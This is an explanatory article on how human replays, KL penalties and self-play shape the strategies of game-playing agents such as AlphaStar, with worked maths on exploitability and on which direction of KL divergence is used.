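# Self-play without human replays: unusual strategies, exploits and what human data does to a learned policy

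## What do self-play, human replays and exploits mean here?

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself. Developers have used it to build programs that beat leading human players at Go, poker and several video games. Some of these programs learned to imitate recorded human games before playing against themselves, while others started from random play and never saw a human game. A program trained without human examples might find tactics that no person would try, or it might miss tactics that people have known for years.

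In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. AlphaStar had learned first from human games and then from matches among versions of itself, and it had beaten two professional players 5–0 each. That month, a reader of an online forum suggested that AlphaStar mainly explored strategies close to human play because it had started from human games. The reader asked whether a version trained purely by self-play would ever discover "proxy plays or other esoteric cheese".

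The terms "proxy" and "cheese" come from human players. Lylirra's *In the Vernacular*, a glossary on the website of the game's publisher, Blizzard, defines a proxy as a production building placed in or near the opponent's base to shorten the distance new units must travel. Cheese is a simple plan that relies on surprise, often stakes everything on one attack, and is easy to stop if the opponent sees it coming. According to Nethaera's *Death by Proxy*, experienced players often have proxy building in their repertoire. Recordings of human games are therefore likely to contain it, while an agent without recordings would have to discover it on its own.

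DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that its agents favoured "cheesy" rushes early in training and dropped them later. All of those agents had begun by imitating people, so the report doesn't show whether the rushes came from human replays or from self-play.

### Policies, replays and self-play

An agent here is a program that acts in a game. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training adjusts. StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, the full technical account of AlphaStar.

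Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, adjusts the weights to predict what people did. The training data are human replays, which are recordings of games that people played. For each recorded game, the training cost in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of learning from StarCraft II replays, is

cost = − Σ log μ(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the person took, and μ is the probability that the policy gave to that action. If the policy gave the person's action a probability of one half, that step adds 0.69 to the cost. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Lowering the cost thus means being less surprised by people. The result depends on which people. Less than one per cent of the replays in *StarCraft II* (2017), an early proposal to learn the game from recordings, came from Masters-level players, whereas the AlphaStar team kept only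 games by roughly the top 22 per cent.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. AlphaStar's basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward depends only on the result, so every win counts the same however the agent played.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In the purest form, the agent plays only against its current version. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent this way for Generals.io, a browser game in which two armies spread across a partly hidden grid and each tries to capture the other's base. One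 network controlled both sides and learned from both sides' moves.

AlphaStar used both imitation and self-play, so the useful comparison is between self-play that starts from imitation of human players and self-play that doesn't.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if a win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each gesture with probability one third. Every strategy averages zero against such a player, so neither player can gain by switching.

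A strategy's exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against it. A player who always shows rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can answer with paper every time. If a player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always shows paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

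A policy with low exploitability does not necessarily win by the largest margin. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who always shows rock, while a player who always shows paper wins every round against that person but is fully exploitable. Exploitability also does not measure how strange a policy looks, since one that experts find bizarre could have no weakness and one that looks perfectly human could have many.

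Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of a game with no single best plan, since each gesture beats one and loses to another. DeepMind's developers likened StarCraft to it for that reason, and self-play in such games may keep cycling through the same strategies. In games as large as StarCraft, researchers generally cannot compute an equilibrium or find the best possible opponent, so they train an attacker and see how much it wins. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attacker might have found it.

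### Five things that people call an unusual exploit

The forum reader had cheese in mind. Writers on game-playing agents use similar words for at least four other things.

A novel strong strategy is a way of playing that experts did not use and that works against good opponents. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes the DeepMind researcher David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play. Silver says the program rediscovered the human joseki and then replaced some of them with its own sequences, which top players now study and use.

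Cheese is players' name for a risky, specialized surprise tactic that wins mainly against unprepared opponents. In a StarCraft example from Nebu's *Game Guide*, the attacker builds two gateways, which train basic infantry, close to the enemy base (a proxy) and attacks immediately. If the defender has scouted the gateways, the attacker has given up a normal economy for very little.

An opponent-specific exploit beats one agent by targeting its weakness and may lose to everyone else. Vinyals and colleagues deliberately produced such exploits by training "main exploiter" agents solely against AlphaStar's main agents, to expose weaknesses that the main agents could then learn to correct. They warned that exploiters may find specialist strategies that are easy to beat.

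A simulator exploit takes advantage of a bug or an unintended feature of the game program. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for instance, agents learned to move by "surfing" on top of boxes, which the designers had not intended.

A private convention is an arbitrary habit that works between copies of one agent and fails with outsiders. Such conventions matter in cooperative games like Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Two copies of an agent might learn to treat any hint about red as an instruction to discard the oldest card, while a newcomer would take the hint to be about red cards.

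Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about another. If an experiment showed that agents without replays invent better openings than agents with them, we could not infer anything about their use of cheese. Human replays contain cheese, so an agent that imitates them might use more of it.

Self-play also rewards these kinds of play differently. A surprise attack loses much of its value when the opponent is a copy that has met it many times. A private convention works because the partner is a copy. A bug stays useful until it is fixed, since both sides can use it, and an equilibrium of the faulty game may well include it. Cheese can also survive at equilibrium. In a game with hidden information, if a player never attacks early, the opponent can skip early defence, so the equilibrium may include an occasional early attack, much as the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors includes playing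 rock a third of the time.

Researchers need different checks to identify what kind of play an agent has come up with. Cheese should fail in a rematch against opponents who have studied it, and an opponent-specific exploit should fail against other strong players. A simulator exploit stops working once programmers fix the bug. A private convention breaks down when the agent is paired with an unfamiliar partner.

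### How human knowledge enters training

An agent can skip imitation and still depend a good deal on people. Human influence is most visible in an agent's starting weights. AlphaStar's developers first trained its network on 971,000 replays, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by very strong players before starting reinforcement learning. The original AlphaGo also started from human games. This early training can have lasting effects. DeepMind's developers attributed AlphaStar's moderate rate of about 280 actions per minute partly to its early imitation of people. During AlphaStar's training, they also repeatedly reset the exploiter agents to the imitation policy, so these agents started from human play each time.

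Human data can go on acting after the start through a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the human prior, the policy learned by imitation. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With π for the agent's policy and h for the human prior, one common form in a given situation is

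KL(π ‖ h) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / h(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. Imagine a choice between expanding the economy and building a proxy, and an agent that has come to choose each half the time. If people proxy in one game out of ten, the penalty is 0.51. If they proxy in one game out of a thousand, it is 2.76. The rarer a plan is among people, the more it has to improve the agent's results to be worth the cost.

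AlphaStar's developers used the KL penalty to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", as quoted in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). The penalty may also make unusual strategies less likely. Of the three StarCraft II agents in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), the one trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy. The author only presumed that the missing penalty was the cause, and three agents are too few to confirm this.

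Replays can also supply goals. AlphaStar's developers randomly drew a summary of a human player's strategy from a game, including the first twenty buildings and units the player made, and gave the agent extra reward for following it during part of training. The reward depended on how many changes it would take to turn the agent's build order into the player's. This could steer even an agent with random starting weights towards human openings.

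Other routes need no recordings. Designers can hand-write rules that reward the agent during the game for things they believe lead to victory. OpenAI Five, which defeated professionals at the team battle game Dota 2, learned without human demonstrations, as Straka and colleagues note, but it learned from frequent hand-designed rewards. Its developers also used fixed scripts to play certain parts of the game, so the agent could not discover anything unusual in those parts.

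The remaining way human data can influence a policy is through the choice of starting situations. If a driving simulator begins each exercise from a logged traffic scene, human drivers have already determined the cars' initial speeds and spacing. The agent may then practise only in situations that human driving produces, even if it never imitates a driver.

"Without human data" can therefore describe very different agents. The table lists the main human contributions to four agents, including the earlier Generals.io agent, which Straka and Schmid (2025) trained with both imitation and self-play in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*.

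| Agent | Taken from human games | Designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Starting weights, KL penalty, sampled goals | Limits on action rate |
| OpenAI Five | No demonstrations | Frequent rewards, scripted sub-systems, a restricted set of heroes |
| Generals.io agent, 2025 | Starting weights | Additional rewards, memory features |
| Generals.io agent, 2026 | None | Schedule of starting distances, memory features |

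The 2026 Generals.io agent comes closest to pure self-play, with random starting weights and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. But a random policy almost never captures a distant base, so Straka and colleagues began training with the two bases two to six steps apart and widened the gap in stages to the full distance. They also gave the network a record of key facts, such as the location of the enemy base once the agent had seen it. These aids reflect what people know about the game but don't show the agent how a person would play.

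Attributing a difference in play to replays requires checking each of these routes separately. The two Generals.io agents differ in their starting weights, rewards and training opponents. The earlier agent trained against a population of policies, while the later one trained only against its current self. If they play differently, any of these three factors could be the reason.

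## What happened when AlphaStar was trained without human replays?

AlphaStar's developers trained one version of the program with no human data. After ten billion steps of practice, it was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in StarCraft II. AlphaStar clearly relied heavily on human games, but an agent this weak is little evidence of how a competent one would play if it had never seen a replay.

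### How AlphaStar used human games

For the imitation stage, Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which have different units and buildings. They then refined these networks on 16,000 winning games by players with a matchmaking rating, Blizzard's measure of skill, above 6,200. In games of Protoss against Protoss, this refinement raised the network's win rate against "Elite", a strong built-in opponent, from 87 to 96 per cent. In online games against people, the imitation networks had a higher average rating than 84 per cent of human players, without any reinforcement learning.

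The developers said they used imitation mainly to give the agent a wide range of strategies. In their example, an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it handles them badly at first and loses more often, so reinforcement learning pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would have to build the right structures and then fly the aircraft well. That takes thousands of steps, and random experimentation is very unlikely to get them all right. A network that has learned to copy human players can build and use aircraft from the start.

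The KL penalty applied throughout reinforcement learning, so the agent kept trying the kinds of plans that people use. AlphaStar also earned extra reward for following a statistic called z, which summarized a player's strategy. It recorded the player's opening build order and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. If the player had built a stargate, which produces Protoss aircraft, and the agent had not, the agent received less reward. During imitation, the developers left z blank a tenth of the time so that the network would also learn to choose a strategy by itself. AlphaStar played its rated games against people without a z.

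A main exploiter went back to the imitation policy once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after four billion steps if it never did. "League exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the whole population of agents, had a one-in-four chance of going back each time they reached a similar milestone. In an October announcement, DeepMind (2019) wrote that the population "starts only with agents trained by supervised learning", which here means imitation of human play.

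The developers chose and tuned the components of AlphaStar's network by how well they performed at imitating human games, so even a version with random starting weights would still use a design influenced by human data.

### What each kind of human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data with an ablation, an experiment that removes components of a system to see what they contribute. They trained several versions of AlphaStar and gave each one an Elo rating, based on 11,000 games. Elo is a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A player with a 400-point lead should win between 73 and 84 per cent of games on the scale used here. (The paper gives two formulas, which don't quite agree. In chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to about 91 per cent.)

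| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| AlphaStar with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in bot, Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in bot, Elite | 603 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Human starting weights, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Human starting weights and KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Human starting weights, KL penalty and rewards for following z | 1,540 |

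Based on its rating of 149, the agent without human data should beat the Very Easy bot in only 25 to 34 per cent of games and the bot that never acts in only 59 to 65 per cent. The developers did not report the matches, but these estimates suggest that the agent often failed to defeat an opponent that did nothing. To win at StarCraft, a player has to find and destroy every enemy building, which an agent that moves its units aimlessly may never do.

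Starting from weights learned by imitating human play made the largest difference, raising the rating by 871 points, compared with 380 for the KL penalty and 140 for z. But most of those 871 points reflect skill the network had already gained from imitation, since a network that only imitated people rated 936. Reinforcement learning improved on that by 84 points without the penalty and by 464 with it. In this experiment, self-play went far beyond imitation only when training penalized the agent for departing from human play.

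The size of each contribution depends on the order in which the developers added the components. The penalty and the z rewards both keep an agent trying varied human strategies, so z might have added more than 140 points without the penalty. The developers also did not test either one with random starting weights, which would have shown whether continually guiding an agent towards human play can make up for the random start.

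All of these versions trained without exploiters, so the ablation does not measure the effect of resetting exploiters to human play. In a separate experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Those exploiters started from weights trained on human replays. Exploiters that started from random play might have played too poorly to find any weaknesses, but the developers did not report trying them.

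### Why the proxy question stayed open

Vinyals and colleagues reported the rating of the agent trained without human data but did not describe its games, so we don't know whether it ever built a proxy. A proxy would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a program that places buildings more or less at random will sometimes place one near the enemy.

Weak agents can behave strangely. In experiments from 2017, agents that learned the full game from random weights never beat the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful of them avoided constant defeat by lifting its Terran buildings, which can fly, out of the attackers' reach. This made it hard for the opponent to win before the time limit ended the game in a tie. No replay had taught the agent this trick. It used the trick because it had no way of winning, and a competent agent would have little use for it.

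The agent trained without human data might have learned to play with more training, or it might not have improved. In the full AlphaStar run, each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or roughly 190 billion steps. The versions in the ablation stopped at 10 billion, which takes a little over two days at that speed. They also trained on only one map, Kairos Junction, and only in Protoss against Protoss games.

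The experiment also didn't test self-play at its best, because the agent had only a reward at the end of each game to learn from, and the developers apparently added nothing to replace the replays. They could have started the agent with an army outside a poorly defended base, which might be the StarCraft equivalent of the short starting distances in the 2026 Generals.io training. With this kind of help, an agent trained without replays might become good enough for researchers to fairly compare how often it and an agent trained with replays build proxies.

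The choice of test opponents may also have favoured agents trained with human data. Some opponents were agents that the developers had trained to follow 17 chosen human strategies, and the other 40 were early agents from the full training run. Because all of them descended from agents trained to imitate humans, an agent that had practised against human build orders was better prepared for the test. This does not explain the rating of 149, because the built-in bots did better on the same test without learning from replays. It could explain some of the 140 points that the developers gained from z.

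### Did human habits keep AlphaStar from using its interface?

AlphaStar's controls gave it some abilities that people lack. A person sees part of the map through a movable camera and selects units with a mouse or through preset groups. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, and it could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities", which they attributed to "the human prior".

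This explanation makes sense. People rarely or never give such commands, so the imitation policy assigns them low probabilities, and the KL penalty discourages the agent from using them. However, the developers did not test it. They cited Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player on the team, who found AlphaStar's control "excellent and precise" but not superhuman, and did not discuss the cause. A test would compare how often agents trained with and without human data use the extra abilities.

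Agents' speed gives some further evidence. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, described a StarCraft II agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai, which they trained much like AlphaStar but with far less computing power. SCC did not act as fast as its interface allowed, which they thought was probably because it had learned from human replays. This restraint weakened during reinforcement learning, when SCC's average rose from 250 to around 400 actions per minute and its peak from below 600 to below 1,000, despite a KL penalty. These speeds are still comparable to those of top human players.

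AlphaStar's developers also varied the limit on how fast their agent could act. When they doubled the limit, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and when they removed it, the rating fell to 1,392. They suspected that the faster agents spent more of their training refining control of individual units and less learning varied strategies. If so, AlphaStar's human prior did not stop it from using speed beyond its normal limit.

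An agent that copies people perfectly would still have an advantage over them, because the interface turns two human actions into one. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, described an agent that the Chinese company Tencent built to play as Zerg. Like AlphaStar, it could select units and give them an order in a single step, while a person has to do one and then the other. In an earlier version that also needed two steps, about 50 per cent of the agent's actions had a real effect, compared with 80 to 85 per cent when it could do both at once.

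### Surprise tactics in the replays

Imitation can also teach an agent to play cheese, since people play it. AlphaStar's developers took strategies from human play for their test opponents, including the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive turrets close to the enemy's base to attack it. TStarBot-X learned from 309,571 human games of Zerg against Zerg, in which Han and colleagues frequently saw worker rushes. In a worker rush, a player sends resource-gathering units to attack the opponent. Han and colleagues trained a copy of their imitation network on games with this tactic and used it as the starting point for exploiters.

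An agent may not learn a tactic well just because it appears in the replays. Han and colleagues found that an agent trained by plain imitation of their data won only 68 per cent of its games against the Elite bot. They then showed the network fewer examples of the most common commands and up to ten times as many examples of rare ones, and the win rate rose to 85 per cent. Without this adjustment, an agent trained on many unusual plans might be unable to carry them out.

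Wang and colleagues, who developed SCC, had trouble getting their agents to learn the reaper rush, a well-known cheese strategy. In this rush, a Terran player attacks very early with a few reapers, fast soldiers that can jump up and down cliffs. Wang and colleagues describe it as common among people and very effective when executed well. Their exploiters started from imitation of human games, but when rewarded only for winning, they had great difficulty discovering the rush and executing it well. The developers then started new exploiters from the current main agent, which was much stronger than the imitation policy, and rewarded them for following the build order of a chosen human strategy. These exploiters became good enough at the rush to force the main agent to learn a defence, which also worked against people.

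If agents that have already seen human games struggle to find the reaper rush, an agent that starts from random play will probably struggle more. In this case replays made cheese more likely, which would contradict the forum reader's suspicion that human data keeps agents away from esoteric tactics.

TStarBot-X shows that agents learn other early attacks more easily. Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's training with far less computing power. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on either a rush with small, cheap, fast zerglings or an early push with sturdier roaches. The whole population of agents produced only a narrow range of units. The developers guessed that the agents had not explored enough, and they responded partly by using more human data, including through the separate networks for particular strategies. They also added hand-written rules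 about which units and buildings the agent needs.

All of these agents had started from imitation, so human starting weights alone do not prevent an agent from getting stuck on a simple rush. The two rushes may differ because zerglings can do damage without much skill, while a small group of reapers needs careful handling. An agent trained without replays might therefore find the crude forms of cheese and miss the refined ones, but neither team tested such an agent.

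### Unusual strategies in other StarCraft agents

SCC's developers used human data in the same ways as AlphaStar's, but SCC still learned a strategy that surprised people. They trained it on 105,034 replays, then used the KL penalty and the z rewards during reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, SCC played much like people do. Wang and colleagues compared 400 of its games with 400 human games on the same map and found similar patterns in the number of bases, workers and barracks, and in the share of marines (basic infantry) among the units.

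In June 2020 SCC beat two professional players, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Against TIME it built large numbers of Vikings, Terran aircraft that can land and fight as walking machines, and used them on the ground, which human players seldom do. Wang and colleagues report that the StarCraft community liked the strategy and that some players began to use it in their own games. By the definitions given earlier, this looks like a novel strong strategy rather than cheese, because people went on using it after they had seen it.

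The paper's summary describes SCC's new strategies as "unseen from human plays", while its main text only calls them rare. The developers did not report how many of the replays contained massed Vikings on the ground. If a few did, SCC could have picked up the strategy by imitation, and self-play could then have shown that it was better than people thought. If none did, SCC must have found it through self-play. In either case, training that started from human replays and constantly pulled SCC towards human play did not prevent it from playing in a way that professionals found new.

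Other developers have replaced replays with a different kind of human help. Two earlier Tencent agents mentioned by Han and colleagues, TStarBot1 and TStarBot2, relied on ready-made high-level actions or hand-written rules, so they did not have to learn everything from individual clicks. Some agents of that period beat the built-in opponents, but according to Wang and colleagues, none could compete with strong human players.

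A more recent project with ready-made actions did produce the proxies the forum reader asked about. In *NeuroPAL*, O'Connor, Lee and Parker (2025) trained agents to play StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, without imitating replays. They used neuroevolution, in which a program creates many neural networks, tests them in games, and makes altered copies of the best ones. Some of the agents built barracks, where Terran soldiers train, close to the enemy's base. O'Connor and colleagues wrote that such tactics "arose purely from evolutionary optimization".

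However, the agents learned by playing against what the paper calls an "in-game agent", apparently the game's built-in computer player, rather than by self-play. Both sides always played as Terran, on one map. The tactics that evolved may therefore exploit weaknesses specific to that opponent. If it responds badly to early attacks near its base, proxies will do well against it even if they would fail against others.

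The agents also had a good deal of help from SteamHammer, an existing Brood War program whose code carried out the commands they chose. Each network had 70 outputs: 56 for units and upgrades, 12 for general commands such as "attack" or "scout", and two for a position on the map. To build a proxy, a network only had to choose a barracks and a position near the enemy. It did not have to learn how to send a worker across the map or control the soldiers afterwards. An AlphaStar agent with random weights would have had to learn all of this.

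The scoring system encouraged aggression too. O'Connor and colleagues gave each network the score

score = 10·B + 100·(K + W) + 1000·(D + P) + 500·(A / T),

where B is the number of buildings the agent constructed, K is the number of enemy army units it killed, W is a value for victory, D is the number of enemy buildings it destroyed, and P reflects its production of army units. A is the number of actions available to the agent and T is the total number of possible actions, so the last term rewards progress towards more advanced options. Destroying one enemy building earned as much as killing ten army units. Soldiers who start next to the enemy's base can begin destroying buildings sooner, so a network could have gained from a proxy even in a game that it went on to lose.

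It is also hard to tell how deliberate the proxies were. O'Connor and colleagues say that their agents placed buildings haphazardly at first and built proxies occasionally. Their example shows two barracks and two supply depots near the ramp to the enemy's base. Supply depots increase the number of units a player can have, wherever they are built. The agent may have been using them to block the ramp, or it may have just put several buildings in the same place. O'Connor and colleagues did not report how often the agents won with proxies, or whether proxies became more common as the agents improved.

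## How does a human starting point change which strategies an agent can learn?

An agent that controls its own units, unlike the Brood War agents, has to get a long series of choices right. Imitating people makes the agent far more likely to complete such a series during practice. But imitation can also make it harder to adopt strategies that people rarely use, depending on how training ties the agent to human play.

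### Finding a plan by chance

Suppose a plan works only if the agent makes ten particular choices, and an agent with random weights makes each one with probability 1 in 100. It would complete the plan on average once in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, attempts. Each AlphaStar agent learned from about 190 billion steps. Even if every step had been a fresh attempt, the chance of a single success would have been about one in 500 million.

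If imitation has taught the agent to make each of the plan's ten choices half the time, it will complete the plan on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent, so with one attempt per match, about 16 of them would contain the whole plan.

Plans are easier to learn in real games than this calculation implies. A plan usually has many workable versions, and if some of its steps help on their own, the agent can learn those steps one at a time. Plans that help only when complete are hard to learn. For example, a barracks near the enemy's base is worse than one at home until the agent trains soldiers there and fights well with them.

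Starting from imitation of human play does not guarantee that an agent will find a plan. Han and colleagues started their Zerg agent, TStarBot-X, this way, but when they copied AlphaStar's training objective without adding hand-written rules, their agents missed many strategies that depend on a rarely made decision. For example, hydralisks are a strong answer to mutalisks, a flying unit, but a player can produce them only after upgrading the main base to a "Lair" and building a hydralisk den. People learn this by reading the unit descriptions and testing it in a few matches. An agent might decide to upgrade only once in thousands of steps, so it needs a huge number of games to learn that the decision mattered.

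Completing a plan once isn't enough either, because a new plan often loses at first, as aircraft did in the example from AlphaStar's developers. Suppose an agent wins 50 per cent of its games with ground units and 20 per cent with aircraft, but would win 70 per cent with aircraft after long practice. If it uses aircraft in a tenth of its games, it wins 47 per cent overall. It can get back to 50 per cent by giving them up, but then it never gets the practice it needs to reach 70 per cent. If imitation had already taught it to win 55 per cent of its games with aircraft, reinforcement learning would push it towards using them more.

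### What the KL penalty allows

Now take an agent that has found a new tactic and can carry it out well. Whether it adopts the tactic depends on the KL penalty. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, which here means the probability of winning after choosing it. As before, π is the agent's policy and h is the human prior. The weight of the penalty is λ. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / h(a)),

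with probabilities that add up to one. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. The total must therefore change at the same rate for every action the agent uses:

Q(a) − λ · log(π(a) / h(a)) − λ = constant.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best policy is the human prior with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. The smaller λ is, the faster the factor grows.

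If the human policy h gives an action zero probability, the learned policy π does too, however good the action is. An imitation network normally gives every action at least a tiny probability, so in practice the agent is heavily penalized for actions humans rarely take but can still take them. AlphaStar's imitation agents, for instance, could build every unit in the game.

Suppose people use a surprise tactic in one game out of a thousand, and it wins 70 per cent of games while standard play wins 50 per cent. With λ = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of using the tactic by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55, and the agent uses it in about 5 per cent of games. With λ = 0.02, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the agent uses it in about 96 per cent of games. The agent uses the tactic half the time when λ is about 0.029. A fairly small change in λ can therefore make a rare tactic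 the agent's normal way of playing.

The penalty can outweigh any possible advantage of an even rarer tactic. If people used the tactic in one game out of a million and λ were 0.05, the agent would use it in only about 2 per cent of games, even if the tactic always won.

A plan can also be rare because it combines several ordinary choices. The penalties for successive decisions add up. An agent that always makes ten particular choices, each of which people make half the time, receives a total penalty of 10 · log 2, or about 6.9, before multiplying by λ. The penalty is almost the same for always making a single choice that people make once in a thousand times.

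The formula removes common human mistakes much more easily than it adds rare inventions. If people make a certain blunder in a fifth of their games, and it lowers their chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, an agent with λ = 0.05 will make it in fewer than one game in a thousand. This may explain why, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, search with a KL penalty predicted the moves of strong human chess and Go players more accurately than imitation alone did, and also played better. Strong players share many habits with weaker ones but blunder less.

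These calculations hold the value of each action fixed, but in self-play the opponent is a copy that can learn to defend. If the defence cuts the surprise tactic's win rate to 50 per cent, the tactic loses its advantage and the penalized agent goes back to using it in one game in a thousand. An agent without a penalty would have no reason to prefer standard play and might keep using the tactic often.

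The penalty favours whatever play is common in the training data, even if it is unconventional. For instance, Han and colleagues started some exploiters from their worker-rush network and penalised them more heavily than other agents for departing from it. Such an exploiter would therefore incur a larger penalty for playing normally than for rushing.

In TStarBot-X, the penalty for departing from the imitation network applied only during the first four minutes of each match. Early rushes happen in that period, so the penalty affected them more than it affected unusual plans later in the game.

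### The two directions of KL

The KL divergence changes if we swap the two policies. KL(policy ‖ prior), the form used so far, weights each action by how often the agent takes it. It is large when the agent often does things that people rarely do. The other form,

KL(prior ‖ policy) = Σ h(a) · log(h(a) / π(a)),

weights each action by how often people take it, so it is large when the agent neglects things that people often do. Researchers call KL(policy ‖ prior) "reverse" and KL(prior ‖ policy) "forward". RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a lecture on training language models, explains that the direction depends on where the samples come from. Imitation learning samples actions from human data, so it minimizes the forward form.

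If training uses KL(prior ‖ policy) as the penalty, the condition for the best policy becomes

Q(a) + λ · h(a) / π(a) = c, or π(a) = λ · h(a) / (c − Q(a)),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the surprise tactic with λ = 0.05, c is just above 0.7, and the agent uses the tactic in about 75 per cent of games.

The agent still uses the tactic 75 per cent of the time if people never use it. The tactic then does not appear in the penalty, which depends only on how often the agent plays the standard way. If the agent plays the standard way with probability s, shifting a little more probability to the tactic gains 0.2 per unit shifted and increases the penalty by λ / s per unit. The two balance when s = 0.05 / 0.2, or 25 per cent.

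The table shows how often the agent would use the tactic under each penalty.

| How often people use the tactic | KL(policy ‖ prior), λ = 0.05 | KL(policy ‖ prior), λ = 0.02 | KL(prior ‖ policy), λ = 0.05 | KL(prior ‖ policy), λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of games | 86% | almost 100% | 78% | 91% |
| 0.1% of games | 5% | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 75% | 90% |

With KL(prior ‖ policy), the tactic's rarity among people makes little difference. But the agent still has to discover the tactic, and an agent that starts from human weights may never try something that people never do. The 75 per cent applies only once the agent has tried the tactic and learned its value.

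The direction of the KL term also affects how much the agent practises a plan it still plays badly. Suppose people use aircraft in a tenth of their games, and the agent wins 20 per cent of its games with aircraft and 50 per cent without them. With λ = 0.05, the best policy under KL(policy ‖ prior) uses aircraft about once in 3,600 games. The forward form, KL(prior ‖ policy), raises this to about once in 70 games, or roughly fifty times as much practice. It is therefore better at keeping a human strategy in use until the agent can play it well.

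This was one of the purposes of AlphaStar's penalty, but it is unclear from Vinyals and colleagues' article which direction of the KL divergence the penalty uses. They say they minimize the divergence "between the supervised and current policy", but they don't give a formula. They also describe the method as distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher. Distillation often uses KL(teacher ‖ student), which suggests KL(prior ‖ policy) here but doesn't confirm it.

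AlphaStar did not use its interface's extra abilities, which its developers attributed to the human prior. Whether the KL penalty explains this depends on its direction. KL(policy ‖ prior) would have discouraged commands that people never give, whereas KL(prior ‖ policy) would have penalized them only to the extent that they replaced normal human commands. If the penalty was KL(prior ‖ policy), a better explanation might be that AlphaStar started with human habits and rarely tried anything else.

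Other developers state which direction of the KL penalty they used. Han and colleagues wrote rules that applied KL(expert ‖ policy) at a few critical moments, such as when the opponent was preparing mutalisks. The penalty was high if the agent gave the expert's choice a low probability. They could remove the rules once the agent had explored these choices enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used KL(prior ‖ policy) to make simulated cars drive more like people.

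Cornelisse and colleagues applied the penalty in situations their agent reached during self-play, not only in situations from the human data. This makes the human prior less reliable when the agent plays unusually. If a StarCraft agent builds a proxy where no person in the replays built one, the prior still gives a probability for every next action, but it extrapolates those probabilities from different situations. The penalty might then push the agent towards actions that no person would choose there.

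In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions of the KL penalty. They trained language models by self-play, with another model judging which of two answers was better, and penalized the trained models for moving away from a reference model (the prior). More weight on KL(prior ‖ policy) made the answers shorter, while KL(policy ‖ prior) raised the raw win rate. For one of the models, a combination of both worked best. The choice of direction can therefore affect what a model learns, although we can infer little about surprise tactics in games from answer length.

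### When the influence of the starting point fades

Human starting weights can have a much weaker lasting effect if training does not keep pulling the agent back towards them. Some self-play methods limit each change relative to the agent's current policy, not a fixed human one. Tang and colleagues describe one such update, in which

new π(a) = current π(a) · exp(η · value of a) / Z.

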